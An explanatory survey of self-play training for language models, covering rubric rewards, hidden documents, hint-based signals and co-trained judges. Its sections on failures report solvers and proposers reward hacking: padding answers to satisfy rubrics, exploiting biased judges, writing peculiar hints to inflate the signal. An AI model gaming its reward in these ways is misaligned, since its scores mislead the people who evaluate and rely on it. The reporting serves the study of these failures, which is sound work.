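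In *Dr. Zero*, Yue, Upasani and colleagues (2026) let both the proposer and the solver search Wikipedia, and the proposer writes questions that may require several linked facts. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the proposer's exactly. The difficulty reward is the one from Absolute Zero, rescaled so that a question earns 1 when exactly one attempt succeeds. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 32.6% on seven sets of factual questions, compared with 32.7% for a search agent trained on human-written questions. A seven-billion-parameter model peaked at 37.2% in the second iteration and fell to 36.0% in the third.

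Both methods need answers short enough for a rule to compare. Essays are too long for this, but a judge can check them for specific facts and arguments.

### Rubrics as rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models using a separate rubric for each question. They point out that checking an answer against a known one is the simplest case of this method, a rubric with a single criterion. For harder questions in medicine and science, OpenAI models that were shown a reference answer wrote 7 to 20 criteria per question, and GPT-4o mini marked the solver's answers.

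The reference answers clearly helped. On 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by doctors, a solver scored 23.9% after training on a judge's overall marks out of ten. It scored 32.0% when trained on rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer, and 35.9% when the model had one. Training on human-written rubrics gave 34.8%, so access to a reference answer seems to have mattered more than whether a human wrote the rubric.

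SCOPE replaces the reference answer with a document, and replaces OpenAI's models with the frozen copy of the starting model.

### One round of training

The proposer, solver and judge begin as copies of the same model. The proposer receives a Wikipedia article and a type of task, makes one to three searches for related material and writes a task. The judge then applies two quality gates. One tests whether a reader could identify the people, places and works in the task. A task that mentions only "John Smith" would fail, but one about John Smith's role in the Jamestown colony would pass. The other tests whether the task relates to the article, but neither tests whether the task has a good answer.

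If the task passes, the judge writes three to five criteria from the article and the material that the proposer found. The solver sees only the task, but it can search Wikipedia too. The judge marks each criterion separately as 1 or 0, with no partial credit, and the rubric score is

g = (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₖbₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where b is the mark for a criterion and w its weight. Kwan and colleagues set every weight to 1, so the score is the fraction of criteria that the answer satisfies.

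The solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer's difficulty reward is 1 − 2|m − 0.5|, where m is the mean rubric score, so it peaks when m is 0.5. This is R-Zero's formula with m in place of the level of agreement. For a task that fails a gate, the proposer receives only a small reward for correct formatting. After 20 training steps, the proposer writes a new set of tasks. A filter keeps those that pass the gates and have a mean score between 0.2 and 0.8, and the solver trains on them for 20 steps. The main experiments repeat this cycle three times.

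The solver's reward is its rubric score multiplied by a length penalty, plus smaller rewards for formatting and for using the search tool. The penalty depends on the answer's length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads and writes. Up to 1,024 tokens, the multiplier is 1. For a longer answer of n tokens, it is

L = 0.05 + 0.475 × (1 + cos(π(n − 1,024)/1,024))

until it reaches 0.05 at 2,048 tokens, where it stays.

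### From a document to a score

One of the source articles describes El Faro, an American cargo ship that sank in a hurricane in 2015 with all 33 crew. In the first iteration, the proposer generated questions about which hurricane it was and how many people died, and both answers are in the article. By the third iteration, it had also found an account of the official investigation and generated a question about whether the loss was an unavoidable accident of the storm or a preventable failure.

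Suppose the judge writes the following four criteria from the two documents, and the solver's essay earns these marks. (The rubric and the essay are invented.)

| Criterion | Mark |
|---|---|
| Identifies the captain's decision to sail into the hurricane's path as the probable cause | 1 |
| Explains how the operator's poor safety management contributed | 1 |
| Identifies unrepaired hull damage as a contributing factor | 0 |
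| Identifies the lack of an enclosed lifeboat as a contributing factor | 0 |

An essay that satisfies two of the four criteria has a rubric score of 2/4 = 0.5. At 900 tokens, it scores the full 0.5 because there is no length penalty. At 1,536 tokens, the penalty multiplies the score by 0.525, which reduces it to 0.26. An essay of that length that satisfied all four criteria would score 0.525, barely more than the 900-token essay that satisfied two.

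Suppose two of the solver's eight essays satisfy one criterion, four satisfy two criteria, and two satisfy three. The mean score is 0.5, so the proposer receives the maximum difficulty reward, and GRPO makes essays like the best two more likely. If all eight essays satisfied the same two criteria, the proposer would receive the same reward because the mean would still be 0.5, but the solver could learn nothing from the identical rubric scores.

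Kwan and colleagues justify the target of 0.5 by showing that the variance of the scores can't exceed m(1 − m), where m is the mean score. This limit is largest when m is 0.5, but the scores reach it only when every answer satisfies either all the criteria or none. In *SPICE*, each answer is either right or wrong, so the variance always equals the limit and a mean of 0.5 guarantees differences to learn from. With a rubric, a mean of 0.5 allows such differences but doesn't guarantee them, because every answer could score 0.5.

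### Why the solver doesn't see the document

The document makes the judge's work easier. To mark an essay on El Faro from memory, a model with eight billion parameters would have to know about the lifeboat. With the investigation's findings in its prompt, it only has to turn that fact into a criterion and later check the essay for it. The solver does not see the document, so it can't copy the facts and has to work out what a good answer needs and search for it.

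Kwan and colleagues call this difference the hidden-rubric gap and define it as

I(G; d | q) = H(G | q) − H(G | q, d)

where G is the rubric, d the document, q the task and H a measure of uncertainty. The gap is the amount by which reading the document reduces uncertainty about the rubric for someone who has already read the task. From the El Faro task alone, a solver might guess that the rubric will require a balanced assessment, but probably not that it will mention a lifeboat. If every criterion were as easy to guess as the one about balance, the gap would be close to zero.

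They argue that self-play can continue only while this gap exists, though they don't estimate its size. A large gap doesn't guarantee a good rubric. For example, the article gives 1975 as the year the ship was built. A criterion requiring that date would be hard to guess, but an excellent essay could leave it out.

### Where new information enters the loop

The case for hidden documents draws on *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026), which asks how a model can learn from data it produced itself. In a closed loop, the tasks, answers and verdicts all come from information already in the model's weights. Rearranging that information can't add to the total, yet models trained this way do improve for a while.

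Their explanation is that the total matters less than what a learner with limited size and computing time can extract. To measure this, they look for the model P, within those limits, that minimises

|P| + E[log(1/P(X))]

where X is the data. The first term is the length of the model's own description, and the second is the amount of the data that it still fails to predict. The learnable information is the first term for the best model. A long string of random digits has almost none, because no model can predict it. A string of zeros also has almost none, because a tiny model predicts it perfectly. The most useful training data lies between these extremes.

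A model can produce such data by itself when a task is easier to set than to solve. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is quick, but recovering them from the product is slow. A solver can therefore build new skills from what it already knows by practicing on tasks that the same model wrote. But this practice can't teach it a fact that is missing from the model's weights, such as that El Faro lacked an enclosed lifeboat.

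Documents can supply such facts, but Liu, Qi and colleagues argue that a fixed collection isn't enough because the loop keeps training on the same material. They want the proposer to look for documents that suit the solver's current weaknesses. SCOPE does this only in part. It samples its source articles from Wikipedia, but the proposer chooses what else to search for and learns from the solver's scores. The starting models were probably pre-trained on much of Wikipedia, so many of these facts may not have been new to them. The solver may have learned mainly how to find and use facts.

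The experiments in *Self-Play Only Evolves* support only part of the argument. On the three kinds of programming task from Absolute Zero, learnable information fluctuated sharply over repeated self-play instead of rising, and the solver got worse. The researchers did not test a loop with documents, and they caution that their measure is new and that learnable information isn't always useful for the task. The comparison in *SPICE* is more direct evidence that documents help.

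### What the training achieved

Kwan and colleagues compared SCOPE with ordinary GRPO training, which used the same frozen judge and about 9,000 existing prompts with rubrics from stronger models. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks of open-ended tasks.

| Model | Before training | Existing prompts | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 41.5 | 43.1 |
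| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 39.0 | 38.5 |

SCOPE did slightly better on two models and slightly worse on the third. The gains were largest on research questions. In creative writing, which was not a training task, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 24.9 to 28.4 with SCOPE but fell to 21.0 with the existing prompts. SCOPE also raised accuracy on short factual questions by 7.8 to 13.8 points.

Some of the improvement came from learning the format for making several searches, which the models mastered in the first iteration. To see what the solver learned after that, the researchers combined the searches of one version of Qwen3-8B with the answer-writing of another. On HotpotQA, whose questions require linking several facts, replacing the first iteration's searches with the third's added 3.6 points, while replacing only the answer-writing added 0.9. On HealthBench, replacing the searches added 0.4 points and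 replacing the answer-writing added 1.3.

GPT-5.4 mini graded all of the open-ended tasks, and GPT-5 mini graded the factual questions. At least three of the open-ended benchmarks, HealthBench, ResearchQA and ResearchRubrics, use rubrics as the training did, so they may reward the same habits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows how misleading this can be, using a model trained on medical rubrics. A panel of three leading models preferred the trained model's answers to the original's on 85.8% of prompts when marking against rubrics, but preferred the original's on 78.4% when judging without them.

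The creative-writing benchmark comes from Arena-Hard, where a model compares pairs of answers, so the gain there is somewhat reassuring, though such comparisons can miss reward hacking too. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately gave a judge a preference for answers that praise themselves. The solver trained with this judge scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while one trained without the added bias scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, the solver trained with the biased judge scored higher, at 10.5 compared with 8.5.

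### Failures that appear in the third iteration

To test the safeguards, Kwan and colleagues removed the quality gates in one run of Qwen3-8B and the length penalty in another. For two iterations, both runs scored close to the full method. In the third, the score fell to 37.4 without the gates and to 32.8 without the length penalty, both below the model's score of 37.7 before any training.

Without the gates, the proposer drifted toward generic tasks that had little to do with the source article. The solver still got middling scores on them, so the proposer earned a high reward for difficulty while the tasks became more and more alike.

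Without the length penalty, the solver wrote longer and longer answers. Its reasoning and answer shared a limited number of tokens, so it eventually shortened its reasoning to fit longer answers, and training collapsed.

Rubrics encourage length because listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing everything that could be wrong with it. In the rubrics that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examines, 90.2% of the weight rewards including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. After training, answers satisfied 42.5% of these criteria, up from 27.6%. On seven-point scales, judges without rubrics rated the trained model's answers 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* adds that a solver can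 satisfy many safety criteria by adding a standard line about consulting a doctor.

SCOPE's rubrics have the same bias, since the judge's instructions call only for positive criteria. When the judge marks an answer, its prompt contains the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document. An essay that included all four facts about El Faro and a false claim about its crew could therefore get full marks. The length penalty limits how much a solver can add, but it applies equally to true and false statements.

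It is hard to know how long a run must last before such problems show. Wang, Hao and colleagues added a bonus to a judge's scores for features such as particular words, set formats or self-praise, then recorded when the solver began to exploit it. Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 in six of the eight settings, and did not begin during training in the other two. Solvers tended to find a bias sooner when the feature was already associated with good answers. Length often is, so SCOPE's solver may have found a bias toward long answers early, with little harm until they crowded out the reasoning.

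SCOPE's main runs gave the solver only 60 training steps, which may be too few to reveal slower kinds of reward hacking. Kwan and colleagues did continue one run for six iterations, or 120 solver steps. Qwen3-8B kept improving and reached 44.8, although the gain per iteration shrank from 2.0 points to 0.4. (J-Zero tries to overcome the plateau under a frozen judge by training the judge too.)

A second judge could give earlier warning of reward hacking. Every 20 steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family on the same answers, and treats a large gap as a sign of hacking. To counter it, the method randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so that the solver never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faults in the rubrics before training begins.

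### The proposer has to keep up

Kwan and colleagues also froze the proposer after the first iteration and continued to train the solver on new tasks from it. Over the next two iterations, Qwen3-8B gained 0.8 points, compared with 3.4 when the proposer kept training. The solver's mean rubric score rose to 0.71 on the frozen proposer's tasks but stayed near 0.5 with the full method.

The frozen proposer still received new documents, so new material alone did not keep the tasks hard enough. Bailey and colleagues saw a similar stall in theorem proving when they froze the proposer. Liu, Jin and colleagues also found that the solver improved less with a fixed proposer.

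### Writing the rubric and marking the answer

SCOPE's judge has two jobs, writing rubrics and grading answers. Kwan and colleagues varied the size of the model for each job from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters while keeping the other at 8 billion. Changing the grader's size hardly affected average scores, which stayed between 41.5 and 42.2. A 4-billion-parameter rubric writer lowered the average by 2.8 points, while a 32-billion-parameter one raised it by only 0.5.

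For example, when the task was to summarise the events behind David Tuckman's plan for an arena and a basketball team in Bellevue, Washington, the smallest model wrote criteria such as "Identifies key events and motivations of Tuckman's initiative", which almost any answer on the subject would satisfy. The 8-billion-parameter model's criteria required answers to include the arena's $150 million cost, the 2001 proposal and the $125,000 that Tuckman paid for the team in 2003. A small grader can easily check whether an answer gives a particular sum, but a criterion that every answer meets gives even a large grader little basis for telling answers apart.

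This fits an earlier finding by Gunjal and colleagues that rubrics help small judges the most. But grader quality mattered much more in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When GPT-4o mini graded answers to medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The solver trained with the weaker grader reached its best HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

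Training length may explain much of the disagreement. Kwan and colleagues compared graders over a single iteration of 20 solver steps, which gave the solver little time to find and exploit a grader's mistakes. The form of the criteria may also matter. In the medical and science experiments, the most common error, 32.9% of the total, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. SCOPE's instructions limit each criterion to a single requirement, but the judge didn't always follow them. For example, one criterion for the Tuckman task required both the cost of the arena and the date of the proposal.

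The graders may also have had similar faults, whatever their size. When the same paper tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a grader on medical answers, 37.1% of its marks gave credit that most of the reference panel would have refused. If SCOPE's graders all came from the Qwen3 family, as the rubric writers in the Tuckman example did, a larger one may have been no stricter than a smaller one.

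## G-Zero, learning from hints without a judge

SCOPE's judge marks answers against facts from a document, but a solver can still learn to exploit it. In *G-Zero*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose training without any judge, even for writing emails, stories and advice. They argue that a judge limits what the solver can learn, because it can't reward improvements it fails to recognise, and that a solver can game a judge by learning which formatting, style or length scores well.

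There is strong evidence that a solver can game its judge. Kuba and colleagues' solver, for example, answered most requests with Python code. It is less certain that the judge limits what the solver can learn, since a judge can often recognise a good answer that it could not have written.

In G-Zero, the proposer writes a hint along with each question. The solver answers once with the hint and once without it, then trains to prefer the hinted answer, without any model comparing the two.

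### From a hint to a reward

The proposer and the solver are separate models that start from the same weights. The proposer is prompted to write a challenging request and a short hint that guides the approach without giving away the answer. One example in the prompt is a request for a resignation email, with a hint to thank the manager for specific experiences, keep the reason for leaving brief and offer to help with the transition.

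The solver first answers without the hint. The method then calculates how likely the solver would have been to write that same answer if it had seen the hint. The average drop per token is the signal, called Hint-δ:

δ = (1/T) × Σ [log P(token | question, earlier tokens) − log P(token | question, hint, earlier tokens)]

where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Suppose the task is to write a slogan for a bakery, and the solver's unaided answer is "Fresh bread every day". The hint suggests mentioning the wood-fired oven. (The example is invented, and each word counts as one token.)

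| Token | Probability without hint | Probability with hint | Drop in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.39 |
| bread | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| every | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| day | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The drops add up to 2.30, so δ is 2.30 / 4 = 0.58, and the hint makes the whole slogan ten times less likely. Real values are much smaller, averaging about 0.05 among the pairs that the method kept in its first round. Even a δ of 0.05 would make a 250-token answer about 270,000 times less likely.

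Huang and colleagues argue that δ is large only when the question is hard for the solver and the hint supplies something the solver lacks. If the solver already knows what the hint says, or the hint is useless, the probabilities should barely change. As the solver improves, the old hints should lose their effect, and the proposer has to find new weaknesses in the solver.

The proposer's reward is δ minus two penalties. The first discourages long hints, which could shift the solver's probabilities through length alone. It subtracts 0.03 for every 100 characters beyond the first 200, so a 400-character hint loses 0.06, more than a typical δ. The second is R-Zero's penalty for similarly worded questions. A pair with a missing question or hint scores −1 or less.

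### Training the solver

After the proposer is trained, its weights stay fixed while it writes a new set of questions and hints. The solver answers each question with and without the hint, and DPO treats the hinted answer as preferred and the unhinted one as rejected. The training prompt contains only the question, so the solver learns to answer as if it had seen the hint. The loss uses the average log-probability per token, which keeps long answers from dominating.

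The method trains only on pairs whose δ falls in the lower half of that round's values, even though the proposer has just learned to make δ as large as possible. Huang and colleagues reason that a very large δ means the hinted answer is far from anything the solver would normally write, and training toward such answers can be unstable. The hint may also have given the answer away. When δ is smaller, the two answers in a pair should be harder to tell apart, so they should teach the solver finer distinctions.

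At the bottom of the range, though, the hint has hardly changed the solver's probabilities. The two answers are then almost like two samples from the same model, so the choice of the better one is nearly random. Huang and colleagues keep these pairs and expect them to add only a little noise.

The choice of filter made little difference in a test on Qwen3-8B-Base. After one round, the model's average benchmark score was 34.96 with the lower half of the pairs, 34.65 with all of them and 34.04 with the upper half, compared with 33.95 before training. Other rules remove hinted answers that are highly repetitive, shorter than 100 characters or more than 2.5 times as long as the unaided answer. The first round's final training set contained only 730 pairs.

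### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of the method. The guarantee assumes that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of d features, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the solver trains with ordinary DPO on all the pairs collected so far. The proposer's questions must also cover the tasks that matter, and the pairs in which the unaided answer was actually better must do little harm in total.

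Under these assumptions, the solver from at least one round is very likely to come close to the best solver that this kind of training could produce. Ignoring constants and logarithms, about d²/ε² pairs are enough to bring the shortfall down to

ε + √η

where η measures the harm from wrong labels. Four times as many pairs would halve ε, but more data would not reduce √η. Wrong labels do less harm when their effects cancel out. If the hints consistently pushed the solver toward, say, needlessly long answers, the errors would accumulate.

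The guarantee is therefore useful only if hinted answers are usually better, which the proof assumes. The proof doesn't use the formula for δ, so the same guarantee would hold for any other way of choosing pairs that left equally few harmful labels, such as using a good judge.

### A bad hint also changes the answer

δ does not depend on the hinted answer at all. It measures how much less likely the unaided answer has become, but not whether anything better has replaced it. In the bakery example, a false hint that the shop sells only frozen bread could lower the probability of "Fresh" just as much as the hint about the oven.

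Without the division by T, the average of δ over many unaided answers is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so any hint that changes the solver's answers has a positive average signal, whether the change is good or bad.

Language models do follow bad hints. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a suggested answer, right or wrong, to multiple-choice questions. When the prompt said the suggestion came from the user's dog, small Qwen and Gemma models shifted toward it by an average of at least 2 in log-odds, enough to raise a probability from 50% to 88%. The shift was still about 0.44 when the prompt said it came from a malicious actor trying to mislead them.

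Suppose a solver gives the right answer 70% of the time and a particular wrong answer 20% of the time. If a hint raises the log-odds of the wrong answer by 2, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 65% and that of the right answer falls to 31%. For a one-token answer, δ would be about 0.8, which the filter would probably discard as too large. But if the same change affected one token in a 100-token answer and the other tokens stayed as likely as before, δ would be only about 0.008, and the pair could easily pass the filter.

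Even an irrelevant hint can have a large effect. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) showed ten models a worked solution and measured how much it shifted the log-probabilities of answers the models had already written to a mathematics problem. The average absolute shift per token was 0.151 for the correct solution and 0.100 for the solution to an unrelated problem.

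Even with a good hint, δ does not reliably show that the unaided answer was flawed. Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, calculated the same quantity with the sign reversed, using correct reference solutions as hints for logic puzzles and competition mathematics. Its average over an answer did not reliably separate right from wrong answers to the same problem. The models made better use of the solution when they first wrote a critique of the answer, which is closer to what a judge does. Even then, the smallest model located a real error in only about a fifth of its wrong answers.

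Part of the shift may come from style. According to *RLCSD* (2026), showing a model a verified solution affects formatting and phrasing more than it affects the tokens that determine whether the answer is correct. This is less of a problem for an email, where style is part of the quality, than for a calculation.

### How good are the hints?

Huang and colleagues do not report how often the hinted answers were better. Their direct evidence on hint quality is two examples from the first round.

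In one example, the task was to write an email asking a non-profit organisation to fund art programmes in schools. The hint advised opening with an anecdote or statistic, presenting the funding request as an investment and naming measurable outcomes. The unaided email was generic, and the hinted one followed all three pieces of advice. The hinted email was also longer, although the task specified a reader with little time. It included a statistic that students in the arts are four times more likely to be recognised for academic achievement, and the method does not check such claims.

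In the other example, the task was to write a single slogan for eco-friendly nappies. The unaided answer listed ten options, including "Eco-Friendly, Eco-Friendly, and Still Gentle". The hinted answer gave one slogan and explained it, which fits the request better, but some users might prefer a choice.

A related method gives a rough idea of how often self-written hints fail. In *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026), a model reviewed its own attempts at customer-service tasks and wrote hints for individual steps. One of the researchers checked 75 of these hints and found that about a third were incorrect or contained nothing useful. That method uses a hint only to adjust the training signal for one step, whereas G-Zero trains the solver to prefer the whole answer generated with the hint.

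A hint's value is easier to measure when the task has a score. *SPADE* (2026), which trains models in games and other simulated environments, compares the average score with and without the hint. An email has no score unless a person or a judge gives it one.

### What the training achieved

Huang and colleagues ran two rounds on each of two models. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for answer length. IFEval tests whether answers follow precise instructions, and AIME is an American mathematics competition. The overall average counts each of IFEval's four scores separately.

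| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B-Base, before | Qwen3-8B-Base, after | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 8.94 | 8.47 | 24.12 | 27.86 |
| IFEval | 52.78 | 54.00 | 67.23 | 68.01 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.42 | 11.15 | 5.94 | 6.77 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.19 | 12.40 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Overall average | 33.95 | 35.43 | 42.77 | 43.90 |

The two largest gains came from different models. On AlpacaEval, Llama gained 3.74 points and Qwen lost 0.47. On AIME 2025, Qwen gained 5.21 points and Llama gained 0.21. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so Qwen solved about one and a half more problems per attempt at the whole set. Every result comes from a single training run.

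Qwen's improvement in mathematics is still interesting because less than a fifth of its first-round training pairs involved mathematics or code. Huang and colleagues think the model learned to break problems into steps from the other tasks. A larger Qwen model picks the winners on AlpacaEval, the test closest to the open-ended tasks that motivated the method, so the evidence that G-Zero can train without a judge still depends on one.

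Better scores also don't prove that the hints were good. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, trained a small model to match the token probabilities of a frozen copy that had extra information and ran in a more deliberate reasoning mode. Accuracy rose by 2.41 points when the copy saw the correct answer, but also by 1.67 when it saw the answer to a different problem and by 1.80 when it saw no answer. G-Zero's training differs, but giving each question a hint written for another one would similarly show how much the hints' content matters.

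The typical value of δ rose between the two rounds. Huang and colleagues interpret this as the proposer writing more sophisticated hints for a stronger solver. It could also mean that the proposer got better at disturbing the solver's probabilities, and the next round gives that explanation some support.

In a third round with Llama, the solver's answers had become so short that the filters rejected all 1,994 candidate pairs. Huang and colleagues partly blame reward hacking by the proposer, which kept raising δ with increasingly peculiar hints that no longer offered useful guidance. They say the per-token loss made the shortening worse, because shortening the preferred answer can raise its average score without making it any better. G-Zero also peaked after two rounds when Chu and colleagues reran it for comparison with J-Zero, gaining only 1.31 and 2.08 points on open-ended tasks.

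## J-Zero, a judge trained alongside the solver

G-Zero uses no judge, partly because a judge might limit what the solver can learn. J-Zero, which Chu and colleagues published in August 2026, addresses the same concern by training the judge along with the proposer and the solver.

Suppose a frozen judge scores emails on whether they are polite, complete and free of errors. At first, the solver's emails differ in these qualities, so the scores separate better emails from worse ones. Once every email has all three, the scores bunch together, and the judge can't reward anything subtler, such as anticipating the reader's objections. The small differences in score that remain are mostly noise, which GRPO amplifies. Chu and colleagues call this limit a ceiling and expect it to rise if the judge keeps learning.

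### One iteration

The proposer and the solver start as copies of the same model, Qwen3-4B-Base or Qwen3-8B-Base in the main experiments, and then train separately. The judge is an existing eight-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork AI. It reads a task and an answer and outputs a single number, without any written reasoning. A logistic function converts this number to a score between 0 and 1, so a raw output of 0 becomes 0.5 and a raw output of 2 becomes 0.88.

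The proposer trains first, for five steps, while the solver and judge stay fixed. Its prompt, adapted from G-Zero's, asks for requests that a real user might make, such as emails, explanations, travel plans and small programs, with no more than about one in six involving mathematics or logic. The reward for a correctly formatted task is

reward = max(0, 1 − average score − repetition penalty)

The penalty is taken from R-Zero. If the solver's answers score 0.35 on average and the penalty is 0.06, the proposer earns 0.59. Like the basic game in Language Self-Play, this formula can reward garbled tasks.

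The updated proposer then writes a larger pool of tasks. The solver answers each one several times, and J-Zero keeps the tasks whose scores have the largest standard deviation. Suppose the answers to one task score 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answers to another score 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48. Both average 0.5, so SCOPE's filter would keep both. Their standard deviations are 0.32 and 0.01, so J-Zero would rank the first task higher. This rule also tends to exclude garbled tasks, because their answers all score badly. Chu and colleagues cite a proof that the expected improvement from training on a task is at least proportional to the variance of its rewards.

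The proposer's reward and the selection rule favour different tasks. As with SCOPE's rubric scores, the average limits the spread, so the standard deviation can reach 0.5 when the average is 0.5, but only 0.22 when it is 0.05. A proposer that fully optimised its reward would therefore write tasks that the selection rule does not favour. A wide spread can also come from the judge's mistakes, for example if it scores answers with bullet points much higher than equally good answers without them.

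The solver trains on the selected tasks for 15 steps of GRPO, with five answers per task and the judge's score as the reward. Finally, the judge trains for eight steps on pairs of answers to tasks set aside for this purpose. Each step uses 64 pairs, for a total of about 500 per iteration.

### Labels that don't come from the judge

Each pair needs a label that marks the better answer. In Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop, the labels came from the model's own scores, so training could reinforce any bias in those scores. To avoid this, Chu and colleagues label each answer according to how the models produced it, which requires neither the judge's scores nor outside supervision at this stage.

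In half of the pairs, the solver and the proposer answer the same task with the same prompt, and the solver's answer is always labelled as better. This label should usually be right, because the solver has trained to answer such tasks and the proposer has trained only to make them difficult.

In the other half, one answer is the solver's single attempt and the other is built from subtasks. The proposer splits the task into three to five simpler subtasks, the solver answers each one, and the proposer combines the results. The combined answer is always labelled as the better one. The idea comes from iterated amplification, a 2018 proposal by Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei for using a weak model to supervise a stronger one by breaking hard tasks into easier parts.

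One of the printed tasks is to plan a week in Paris for a New York family with children aged 8 and 10. The proposer split it into choosing transport, finding hotels, planning activities, suggesting restaurants and formatting the itinerary. Other tasks divide less naturally. For a character sketch of an eighteenth-century aristocrat, the last subtask was to "craft the tone and style", which the solver can hardly do separately from the writing.

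The pairs that compare the solver with the proposer give the judge examples of answers worse than the solver's usual ones. If the judge were trained only on these pairs, it might learn to recognise the solver's current level and nothing better. The pairs with combined answers are meant to give it examples of answers that the solver can't yet produce in one attempt.

The labels are less independent of the judge than the rule suggests. The judge's score for an answer can't affect that pair's label, but its earlier scores have trained the solver to write answers the judge scores highly. If the judge overrates long answers, the solver's answers will probably be longer than the proposer's, and a label that always favours the solver will teach the judge to prefer length even more.

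### One pair through the loss

For each pair, the Bradley-Terry model uses the judge's raw outputs as scores to compute p, the probability that the answer favoured by the label is better. The judge trains on the loss −log p.

Suppose the judge scores the combined Paris itinerary 0.8 and the single-attempt one 1.8 (invented numbers). The combined itinerary is labelled as better, but these scores imply only a 27% chance that it is, so the loss is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training raises the first score and lowers the second. If they move to 1.2 and 1.4, the probability rises to 45% and the loss falls to 0.80.

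The update also changes the solver's rewards. An itinerary like the single-attempt one would have scored 0.86 before the update and would score 0.80 after it, while one like the combined itinerary would rise from 0.69 to 0.77. After a few more such pairs, the combined kind could score higher, and the solver would then learn to write itineraries like it without splitting up the task.

The loss pushes on each of the two outputs with a strength of 1 minus the probability that the judge gives to the label, which is 0.73 here. If the judge had already preferred the combined itinerary by one point, the strength would have been 0.27. Pairs on which the judge and the label disagree therefore have the most influence. This helps when the judge is wrong, but when the label is wrong, the loss pushes hardest against the judge's correct verdicts.

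### How often the labels are right

To test the labels, Chu and colleagues showed the pairs from each iteration to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic. They presented each pair in both orders, dropped ties and counted how often Claude chose the answer labelled as better.

In the first iteration, Claude agreed with 87.9% of the pairs that favoured the solver over the proposer, but in later iterations it agreed with only about 66%. Chu and colleagues attribute the fall to harder tasks, on which neither model does well and the gap between them narrows.

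In the first iteration, Claude agreed with only 21.1% of the pairs that favoured the combined answer. The combined answers were usually worse, so the judge mostly learned to prefer the worse answer from these pairs. Agreement stayed below 50% for three iterations, rose above it in the fourth and later reached roughly 70 to 80%. Chu and colleagues explain that splitting a task helps only once the solver can reliably answer the parts.

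Since the judge trains on equal numbers of each kind, about 54.5% of its labels agreed with Claude in the first iteration, little better than chance. Agreement later rose to around 70%. The early wrong labels all favoured combined answers, so they were less likely to cancel out than random errors.

They seem to have done little damage, perhaps because the judge made only eight small updates in each iteration. Leaving out the combined answers until the fourth iteration might work better, but Chu and colleagues don't report trying this. Without an outside model such as Claude, it would also be hard to know when to start including them.

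### Does the judge improve?

Multi-Agent Evolve did not show whether its judge became more accurate. Chu and colleagues tested J-Zero's judge after every iteration on RM-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with known labels that was not used in training. Average accuracy rose steadily from 92.61% to 93.95%. The largest gain, 3.70 points, was in chat, the category closest to the proposer's tasks. Accuracy rose by 1.24 points in mathematics and 0.34 in code, and barely changed in safety, where it was already above 98%.

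RM-Bench also separates pairs by style. The better answer is the more elaborate one in easy pairs and the plainer one in hard pairs, so a judge that rewards polish will get the hard pairs wrong. Accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on the hard pairs and fell from 97.40% to 96.66% on the easy ones. A growing preference for polish should have had the opposite effect, so this is good evidence that feedback through the solver's style did not dominate, at least over ten iterations.

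### What the training achieved

Chu and colleagues compared J-Zero with their own runs of R-Zero and G-Zero. The average for checkable tasks covers mathematics, general reasoning and IFEval. The average for open-ended tasks covers AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and a creative-writing benchmark.

| Method | 4B, checkable | 4B, open-ended | 8B, checkable | 8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.91 | 9.58 | 50.67 | 13.23 |
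| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 | 54.99 | 15.54 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 | 53.07 | 15.31 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 | 58.55 | 23.41 |

J-Zero scored highest on every average. It beat R-Zero even in mathematics (51.20 to 48.36 on the smaller model), although R-Zero trains only on mathematics problems and J-Zero's prompt discourages them. On AIME 2025, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 6.67% to 15.83% with J-Zero and to 7.92% with R-Zero.

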